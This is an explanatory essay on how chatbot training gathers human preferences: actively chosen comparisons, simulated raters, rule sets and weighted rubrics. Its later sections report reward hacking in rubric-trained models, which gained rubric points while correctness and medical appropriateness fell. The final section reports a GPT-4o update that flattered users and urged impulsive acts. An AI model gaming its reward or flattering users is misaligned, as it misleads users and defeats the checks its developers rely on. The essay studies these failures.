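The 100 predictions come from 100 extra heads, small networks at the end of the reward model that turn its internal description of an answer into a score. Asghari and colleagues used one main head to train the chatbot and the extra heads to choose questions. The extra heads made the model less than 5% larger. Each one sums the outputs of two networks, one trained on the choices and one left at its random starting values. Training brings the heads' predictions together for answers like those already judged, but their predictions for unfamiliar answers still differ because their untrained networks have different random values.

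Chatbots updated this often were known to improve for a while and then collapse in performance. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive amount, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for every answer. Without the nudge, the signal is p − 0.5, where p is the predicted probability that the answer will beat its rival. A positive signal makes the chatbot more likely to write such an answer, and a negative one makes it less likely. If p is 80% for the better answer, that answer gets +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. A nudge of 0.01, for example, would change these signals to +0.31 and −0.29.

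This prevented the collapse in their tests. One plausible reason is that making a bad answer less likely makes everything else more likely, including nonsense, so it is safer to reinforce good answers slightly more strongly than to penalize bad ones.

### Why disagreement isn't a close call

An average prediction of 50% from the reward model can mean two different things, so the pairs closest to 50% are not necessarily the most informative ones to ask about.

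| Predictions of the 100 heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 |
| All 90% | 90% | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the third row, every prediction is 0.4 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16.

In the first row, the heads agree that raters would split evenly, so another choice wouldn't help show which heads are more accurate. In the third row, some heads predict a 90% chance that a rater picks the first answer and others predict 10%, so at least half of them must be badly wrong. If a rater does pick the first answer, the 90% heads gave that choice nine times the probability that the 10% heads did.

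The two cases correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. If p is one head's prediction and p̄ is the average over all heads, then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side measures how uncertain the next choice is. On the right, the first term is the randomness in raters' choices, and the second is the reward model's uncertainty about the probability of each choice. More data can reduce only the second. For the first row this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the third row 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried asking about the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50% and did no better than with random pairs. They suspect that the method mostly selected pairs on which people's choices were noisy.

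One request in the Gemma experiment asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which a rater can tell apart at a glance.

Researchers still disagree about which pairs are best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and report equal or better results with as little as one sixth of the data. The two kinds of pair serve different aims, since near-ties help a reward model rank similar answers correctly, while pairs with a large difference give a chatbot clear examples of good and bad answers.

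*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), published in November, describes a program that asks for a judgment only when several reward models disagree about which of 20 answers is best, and labels the remaining requests itself. But it drops pairs that are too close by the models' average prediction, roughly those with a predicted choice rate between 29% and 71%. This second filter would remove the first two rows of the table above and keep the third. It would also remove many of the close calls that did the most damage when Wu reversed them.

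### Ten times fewer choices, or a thousand?

Asghari and colleagues measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the stand-in for the raters would prefer the trained chatbot's answer to the original's on 1,000 new requests. In their example of what improved, the chatbots had to work out how far a person walked, given that walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 would have taken the person 20 km farther. The chatbot trained with offline RLHF set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the listed options was correct. The one trained with the new method gave a shorter answer and got the right result, 50 km.

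The paper's most striking figure is a projection. It says that a million choices under the new method would match a billion under the old one, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the following curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants that differ between the methods. Going from 20,000 choices to a million multiplies the new method's data by 50. To keep up, the old method would have to go from about 200,000 choices to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. On these curves, each time the new method's data doubles, the old method's data must therefore grow to about 4.5 times its previous size to match the improvement.

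The experiment had only 200,000 training requests, with one choice for each, so a billion choices is 5,000 times as many as it used. The formula also assumes that both chatbots would eventually win every comparison. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that win rates seemed to level off, because a reward model of a given size can learn only so much. If that happens here, the curves will be wrong at the large numbers of choices used in the projection. The thousandfold gain therefore depends on the choice of formula, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured.

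### Updating more often or asking better questions?

Unlike the standard method, the new one updates the models continuously and chooses its questions. Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods that help separate the effects of these two changes.

| Method | Updates | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Once, after all the choices | Two random answers from the original chatbot |
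| Periodic RLHF | Every 25,600 choices, retraining from the start | Two random answers from the latest chatbot |
| Online RLHF | Every 64 choices | Two random answers out of sixteen |
| Information-directed exploration | Every 64 choices | The pair with the most varied predictions |

The last two methods differ mainly in how they pick the pair, so the gap between them shows what choosing the questions adds. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't quantify either effect, though its conclusion calls both gains enormous. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that periodic and online RLHF both helped but neither closed the gap. But at 20,000 choices, periodic RLHF could not have helped, because it hadn't yet reached its first update.

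The 2024 study gives a clearer estimate of how much the choice of questions matters, because the chatbot, Gemini Nano, never changed. Only the reward model learned, and the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each request. The best method for choosing questions was double Thompson sampling. It picks one of the reward model's ten heads at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different second answer. This tends to produce pairs in which either answer could be the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000.

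The variance rule did well at first in that study but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting answers already known to be poor. Unlike the expected value of information, the rule counts uncertainty even when resolving it couldn't change the final decision. The Gemma experiment also used the variance rule, which may work better there because a chatbot that keeps improving stops writing poor answers. But the experiment didn't compare the rule with double Thompson sampling.

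According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of requests. Their own 2024 result was already larger. The baselines also differ. A tenfold gain over offline RLHF reflects both better questions and continuous updates, so it can't be compared directly with a gain over a method that already updates continuously. Singhal and colleagues measured this second kind of gain. Over 30,000 judgments, their method consistently beat the best earlier method, but by less than it beat the simpler ones.

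Other researchers will find it hard to check the Gemma result. The requests came from an internal collection, and the paper says it isn't meant to give enough detail to reproduce the experiment.

### A simulator in place of raters

Every choice came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma, and trained on real human choices. This simulator scored both answers and chose between them at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Using a larger model was sensible because people's judgments are probably also too complicated for a small reward model to represent fully.

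The choices contained some errors. The 2024 study used a similar simulator, which gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. The earlier formula for agreement implies that it picked its less likely choice about a quarter of the time, at least as often as the human raters did in most of the chatbot studies. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this to asking a pool of different raters, since they think one person would be unlikely to contradict themselves. The repeat studies of kidney patients and chatbot answers suggest that people contradict themselves quite often.

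However, all of this error was random, so more answers can fix it. Fatigue didn't affect the simulator, and it had a score for every answer, whereas people often respond without having a preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The variance rule could handle a rater who has no preference and answers at random, because the heads would learn to predict 50% and the program would stop asking. But a rater without a preference may always pick the longer answer. The heads would then all learn to predict that the longer answer is better, and the program would also stop asking.

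The simulator also determined the win rates. If it overrated answers with bullet points, a chatbot that learned to use more of them would score higher, even if people didn't like its answers any better.

Real raters would also complicate the schedule, because each round has to finish before the next can begin. Twenty thousand choices take about 313 rounds. If 64 raters worked at the same time and took five minutes per comparison, they would need about 26 hours, which is feasible but very different from the weekly batches Meta collected.

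Raters also know different things. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose both the question and the rater, for example by sending a medical comparison to someone with medical knowledge. The Gemma experiment couldn't test this, because all the choices came from a single set of scores.

### Are informative questions harder to answer?

The reduction in comparisons depends on raters answering the selected questions about as well as they would answer random ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how a program can select questions that people can't answer reliably. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast its owner wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Under one popular method of choosing questions,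 even two identical options count as a perfect question.

Their alternative scores each pair by taking the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty the person would feel when answering. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If every head predicts 50%, the pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, it scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. This method is close to the variance rule.

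Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing, and on 12 who judged a real robot's movements. People found the questions chosen by the new method easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the program learned from those questions. But the researchers didn't ask these participants any random questions, so the study doesn't show that informative questions are easier than random ones.

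Their method also treats a question as difficult only when the two options are about equally good, but chatbot answers can be hard to compare for other reasons. In the Gemma experiment, the least informative pair for a reading exercise about a 1933 order on gold was two almost identical sentences. The most informative pair was two explanations, several paragraphs long, that supported the same conclusion in different ways. A careful rater would have to check both against the article.

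On moral questions, people's answers may also change as they answer more of them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied this problem with simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, such as choices between two kidney patients. The table gives results for the better of two ways of choosing questions.

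| Behaviour of the simulated people | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| More mistakes when the options are close | Better, even with many mistakes |
| Weights that vary from one question to the next | About the same in most cases |
| One early change of mind, five attributes | Worse at first, usually better within 20 questions |
| One late change of mind, ten attributes | Often the same or worse |
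| Rules very different from those the program assumes | About the same |

Chosen questions did worst after a change of mind, because the program had picked them based on answers that no longer held. This was a greater danger than ordinary mistakes on close calls. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people answer both chosen and random questions.

An earlier study of this kind, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023), asked 193 online workers how hospitals should share out intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person made ten comparisons chosen by a program and ten random ones. The program used each set of answers to recommend one of 25 policies, and the person then compared the two recommendations. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy based on the chosen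 comparisons and 61 preferred the one based on the random comparisons. Each policy was described by 14 figures, so choosing the comparisons can help even when they take some effort to answer. But finding a good policy among 25 is much easier than training a chatbot.

Studies that trained reward models on real human choices are less encouraging. Gleave and Irving had a program pick 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons that people had already made between summaries. Neither the variance rule nor a form of Thompson sampling did better than picking at random. In a separate test, disagreement between their reward models correlated only weakly with the actual errors (at most 0.36). Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because all of them started from the same language model. The fixed random networks in Gemma's extra heads are meant to prevent this similarity, although those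 heads also share a single language model.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for robot-control tasks. With choices collected from many people, none of the methods it tested learned better from selected questions than from random ones, though none learned very well from either. Both studies relied on existing comparisons, and a program that can pick from 120 new pairs for each request may find better questions. The new chatbot studies don't settle whether this works with people, because Melikidze and colleagues used an AI judge and Singhal and colleagues used a reward model rather than people.

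A rough calculation shows how hard the chosen pairs can be before the tenfold saving disappears. If the difficulty makes raters reverse an extra 15% of their choices at random, predictions of 90% and 10% become 78% and 22%, and their variance falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Each choice is then about half as informative, so the developer needs about twice as many. If each comparison also takes twice as long, the cost rises from $26,000 to about $104,000, still well below the $260,000 for random pairs. With 30% of choices reversed and the same doubling of time, the variance falls to 0.026 and the cost rises to about $325,000, more than random pairs would cost.

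Before committing to the method, a developer could check which case applies by mixing random pairs in with the chosen ones and repeating a few of each. This would show whether raters take longer on the chosen pairs or contradict themselves more often on them.

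## Rules and rubrics: judging a chatbot answer one aspect at a time

Even a well-chosen comparison of two whole answers doesn't show why the rater preferred one of them. The flight-booking program avoided this problem by asking about one factor at a time. AI developers have similarly tried asking whether a chatbot's answer breaks a specific rule or meets a criterion, then combining the results into one score.

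### Sparrow's 23 rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot built by the AI company DeepMind. They divided the goal of a helpful, correct and harmless chatbot into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". To write the rules, they drew on published research on harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert.

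Sparrow's raters sometimes picked the best of several replies, as in ordinary RLHF, and these choices trained a reward model. At other times they saw a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. These judgments trained a separate rule model, which estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the reward model's score with the rule model's average score across the rules.

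To find out whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the model Sparrow started from. Raters tried to make the model break one specific rule in half of the conversations and say anything harmful in the other half. Other raters then judged every conversation against the specific rules and against a general rule banning harmful statements. They agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it had broken the general rule (0.37).

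Models also seemed to need less training data when the rules were specific. The researchers trained two kinds of model to detect whether the chatbot had broken any rule, first on about 377 conversations and then on half of them. The table shows how often each model rates a conversation with a violation as riskier than one without, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Half the conversations | All the conversations |
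|---|---|---|
| Judges harm in general | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Judges each rule separately | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The model that judged each rule separately did better with half the conversations than the general model did with all of them, but it may not have needed fewer labels. For this test, two raters had judged each conversation against each rule. The rule-by-rule model learned from all those judgments, while the general model learned only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. Normally, each rater judged only the rule they had tried to break, and the study doesn't measure the saving under those conditions. The two models also had different designs, which may explain part of the gap.

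Raters who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training did little to reduce insults, stereotypes, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on the rules against these, out of concern for raters' well-being. Sparrow could also search the web, where it often found pages that seemed to support a bad answer.

### Five scores for every answer

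Sparrow's raters judged whether it had broken a rule, but many qualities of an answer are a matter of degree. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contractors scored about 37,100 chatbot answers on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers wanted separate scores because their work with an earlier public dataset had produced answers that were mostly helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, too simple or too long.

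In *HelpSteer2* (2024), overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Length can still matter to raters despite the low correlation for verbosity, so these figures are not weights for how much raters care about each aspect. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2. Its effects on the helpfulness score can cancel out if some raters want long answers and others want short ones, or if the best length depends on the request.

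The correlation for correctness may also be misleadingly high, because a rater who likes an answer may give it good marks for everything. In that case, five scores provide much less than five times the information of one. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on rankings, though they often keep scores like these as additional information.

### A rubric for each request

Correctness and coherence are useful for judging almost any answer. A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for what a particular answer should contain, and often weights them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer gets five points for recommending the right dose of sodium bicarbonate, four for explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first, and two for interpreting one of the test results, among other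 criteria.

An AI model usually checks the criteria. If c is 1 for each criterion the answer meets and 0 for each one it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, the score is:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes the reward as a weighted sum. A rubric can score any number of answers to the same request, while a comparison covers only two. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question during training, and the same rubric applied to all 16.

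One of their experiments used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 3,500 of these and tested them on 1,000 others. The copies differed in the information the AI judge had when it rated their answers from 1 to 10.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
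|---|---|
| Only the request | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each improved the score by about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer improved it by 12. Rubrics written by people did no better than these, so the expert knowledge in the reference answers may have mattered more than who wrote the criteria. A fixed list of general criteria worked worse than rubrics written for each request.

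But HealthBench is also a collection of rubrics, so it may miss the same qualities the training rubrics miss. The same AI model also judged answers in both training and the test, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on both.

### One weight, two verdicts

In the experiment above, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion, 0.7 for "Important" and 0.3 for "Optional". Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever," and the judge scores two answers using a rubric with these weights.

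| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Takes the baby's age into account | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to measure the temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Points out of 3.1 | | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Answer B wins by 68% to 55%, although it leaves out the warning signs, the only essential item. If their weight rises from 1.0 to 1.5, A wins with 2.2 points out of 3.6 (61%) to B's 2.1 (58%). A wins at any weight above 1.4.

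This is an additive utility function. Each criterion is an attribute with two possible values, and its weight is how much meeting it adds to the score. Four attributes make 16 possible outcomes, and four weights are enough to score them all as long as no criterion changes the importance of another.

For the EQ-5D health questionnaire, researchers interviewed about a thousand members of the public to estimate 20 such weights. Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights themselves, and AI models wrote most of their criteria. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules, and its rule score was a plain average, so threatening someone counted the same as breaking any other rule. Raters influenced Sparrow by choosing between replies, but nobody asked them how much each rule should count. Clinicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a worried parent may want different things from an answer.

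In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the importance labels slightly raised the HealthBench score, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The judge again gave a single rating, so this doesn't show what would happen with a weighted sum. An average over 1,000 conversations could also hide a few serious mistakes like the one about the baby.

Developers could estimate the weights from people's choices. If the other three weights are right, a parent who prefers answer A gives the warning signs a weight above 1.4, and one who prefers answer B gives them a weight below 1.4. With enough comparisons, a program could estimate all four weights, much as the kidney researchers estimated how much each patient attribute mattered to people.

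Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, avoid assigned weights in another way. They borrow a statistical model that psychologists use to score exams, in which some questions measure a student's ability better than others. Their method infers an answer's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. It scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method and can reduce the number of requests to the AI judge. But it assumes all the criteria measure one underlying quality, and people may not care about a criterion that distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

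### Asking which features matter

A program that estimates weights from people's choices can also ask them why they chose as they did. Basu, Singhal and Dragan tested this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) with 10 people who had at least a year's driving experience. They watched pairs of simulated drives and chose the one they preferred from each pair. For half of the questions, they also said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, had mattered most to their choice.

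Each person answered 20 questions of each type. The program learned one driving style from the plain comparisons and another from the comparisons with reasons. Each person then compared the two styles in 10 new situations, and they chose the style learned with reasons 74% of the time.

The extra question may also have improved the comparisons. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people chose the drive that suited them better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their estimates imply that people would choose a drive that was better by one unit 83% of the time in plain comparisons and over 99% of the time when they also gave a reason. But the program had selected different pairs of drives for the two conditions, and the pairs in the questions that asked for a reason differed in fewer features, which probably made them easier to compare.

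*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people don't mention. In its task, people compared mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour, the program treats the other five features as irrelevant to the choice. It can then swap any combination of those five between the two mushrooms and record the same preference. If the mushrooms differ in every feature, this turns one answer into 32 comparisons.

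The method learned more accurate scores from fewer comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered, though the researchers give no single figure for how many fewer it needed. It also did better in a similar test that used people's written descriptions of their flight preferences. However, a person who mentions only colour may still care a little about smell. The program would then add as many as 31 comparisons based on the false assumption that smell doesn't matter to them.

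Peng and colleagues also tested the mushroom task on 36 people, each of whom answered 30 questions of one type. Those who compared whole mushrooms, compared individual features and described what mattered did not take significantly longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms. Oddly, people who made both kinds of comparison but gave no descriptions did take longer. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the extra questions take no extra time. The researchers also told participants which mushrooms counted as tasty, so the answers didn't express the participants' own tastes.

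In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of robot paths and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Raters preferred the resulting behaviour, but there were only three of them, and a simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards helped about as much as the reasons did.

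All these methods need features that people can name. Researchers can list these features in advance for mushrooms and driving, but it is much harder to list everything that might make someone prefer one chatbot answer to another.

### What happens to an attribute that isn't on the list

The most serious objection to lists of criteria is that a system trained to score highly on a list may sacrifice whatever the list omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, state conditions under which this is certain to happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. A robot maximizes a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

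Suppose a chatbot answer has two attributes, completeness and readability, and its value to the reader is their sum. The reader's attention is limited, so the squares of the two attributes can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in an example about recommending online content. Suppose also that the rubric rewards only completeness.

| Completeness (rubric score) | Readability | Value to the reader |
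|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The rubric score increases with each row of the table, while the value to the reader rises slightly and then falls well below where it started. A developer who tracked only the rubric score would miss this decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The result may still be acceptable, since the minimum may be tolerable and gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. Their main theorem adds the condition that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. This can happen, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what must be given up for it. Then, for any level of utility, however low,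 the robot will end up below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the list omits and however the robot optimizes.

The theorem assumes that attributes compete, so that improving one makes another worse. A chatbot can often correct a spelling mistake without making anything else worse, so a rubric that omits spelling may do no harm. The theorem also describes optimization taken to its limit, and real training stops earlier. In the table, stopping at a completeness of 7 would have left the reader slightly better off. The theorem doesn't give the point at which further optimization starts to make a real chatbot's answers worse, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

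In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. Strong AI judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's.

| Quality | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
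| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Most of the gains were on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something. A longer answer with more claims meets more of these criteria, but it can also contain more mistakes and takes longer to read. This fits the theorem well, although the evidence is only correlational and depends on the AI judges' ability to recognize good answers.

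### Making criteria depend on each other

A rubric can include everything that matters and still fail, because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for an important one, as the two answers in the fever example showed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect by training Qwen3-4B, another small language model, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. It then scored the model's answers on coverage, the share of points they earned on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and on appropriateness. Appropriateness depended on separate criteria from physicians that the training hadn't used, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

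| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose and appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. Coverage is the kind of score Gunjal and colleagues used to measure success, so their results could hide a similar decline in appropriateness.

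The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what the rubric rewarded. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. A model trained on this reward can therefore gain much more by mentioning medical terms than by getting the main decision right.

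The remedy in the table's last row is to group related criteria and give points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the fever example, the warning signs and the baby's age could form one group, and the two pieces of practical advice another. Answer A meets both criteria in the first group, so it would keep its 1.7 points. Answer B considers the baby's age but doesn't list the warning signs, so it would lose the 0.7 points it got for age and fall from 2.1 to 1.4, which means A would win with the same weights.

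Such a score is no longer additive, but it is a GAI utility function with one factor for each group. Eliciting a GAI function normally takes more questions than eliciting an additive one, but here the all-or-nothing rule fills in each factor's table. But nobody has checked that the rule matches what people want. A parent might well value a list of warning signs even if it ignores the baby's age.

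*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) suggests that asking people might not be too hard. Its questions ask about a few features of a robot's reward and hold all the others fixed, much like local questions. It found that simple questions without interactions were enough to recover a reward with hundreds of interaction terms. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people say which features depend on the situation and asks extra questions only about those.

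In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also added a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. These clauses add attributes that the original rubric left out, which grouping alone cannot protect. Even with the clauses, appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model.

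The damage also depended on the subject. In creative writing, both AI judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the model trained with a weighted sum in almost every case. In science, one judge preferred the trained model 99% of the time and the other preferred the original 90% of the time, so that comparison doesn't show which model was better.

### Keeping an overall judgment

Another remedy is to also ask raters which answer is better overall. A rater who dislikes a rambling answer can then reject it even if no criterion mentions rambling. Sparrow's training combined overall choices with rules partly for this reason. The rules were still needed, because training on overall choices alone made Sparrow more popular with raters but also more likely to break the rules.

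Raters agreed less about the general rule against harm than about the specific rules, but the general rule helped find gaps in them. Among 566 conversations in which raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 revealed harms that no specific rule covered, mostly involving misinformation or dangerous information.

In the medical experiment, having the judge score the whole rubric at once, instead of adding up separate verdicts, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score systematically fell as the total rose. Their method looks for qualities that explain overall preferences but are missing from the rubric, and adds them. It generally produced better answers in tests on chat, science and medicine.

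But overall judgments have the same problems that made developers want rubrics. Raters disagree more, and they may miss an error that a specific question would have helped them notice. Many of the people who chose between Sparrow's replies had never worked on its rules, so they may have picked replies that broke the rules.

### Revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it is. In the example with completeness and readability, this would prevent any harm but also any progress, because completeness can't rise above 6 while readability is held at 8. Something similar happened in the medical experiment, where a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only once the model had stopped learning.

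The other remedy is to update the list as the robot works. At each step, the list should contain the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, completeness starts at 6 and readability at 8. A small gain in completeness then takes fewer resources than the same gain in readability, so the list should contain completeness. When completeness reaches 7.1, the two gains take the same resources, and the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates lead to steady improvement, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly. Combining both remedies gives the best possible outcome under their assumptions.

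The proof assumes that the person always knows which attributes currently matter most, including those not on the list, but elicitation is supposed to find that out. The assumption also means that the person has to keep answering questions after the first round.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds new criteria during training, based on differences between the current chatbot's answers and those of a reference model. If the chatbot starts to ramble, for example, the method can add a criterion against rambling, even if nobody thought of one in advance. The method improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric.

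### Values written in words

Some developers also write down the values themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives no numerical weights. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, a chain of command helps settle conflicts between the spec's objectives. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. Most guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change.

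This avoids one weakness of a weighted sum, because pleasing the user can't make up for breaking one of OpenAI's firm rules. It also lets much of the elicitation happen in the conversation. A user who wants short answers can ask for them, and OpenAI doesn't have to estimate how much the average person dislikes long ones.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to decide which instructions to follow based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still sets the firm rules and the defaults that apply when a user says nothing.

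OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. The model therefore has to make many of the trade-offs that a rubric would settle with weights.

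Writing a specification like this costs far less than collecting a million comparisons, and it can include values that no rater would think of while comparing two answers. But people may agree with its wording and still disagree about what it requires. One parent might think an answer shows more care if it starts with the warning signs, while another might think so if it first explains how to make the baby comfortable. OpenAI would still have to show parents both answers to learn which one they prefer.

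## User clicks and AI judges: cheaper substitutes for paid raters

Developers usually pay people to say which of two answers they prefer, but ChatGPT's users rate answers for free. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and any of them could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. AI models can also judge answers, for about a cent per comparison. Developers have trained chatbots on both user ratings and AI judgments, and both can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix.

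### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a safety concern, and later recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

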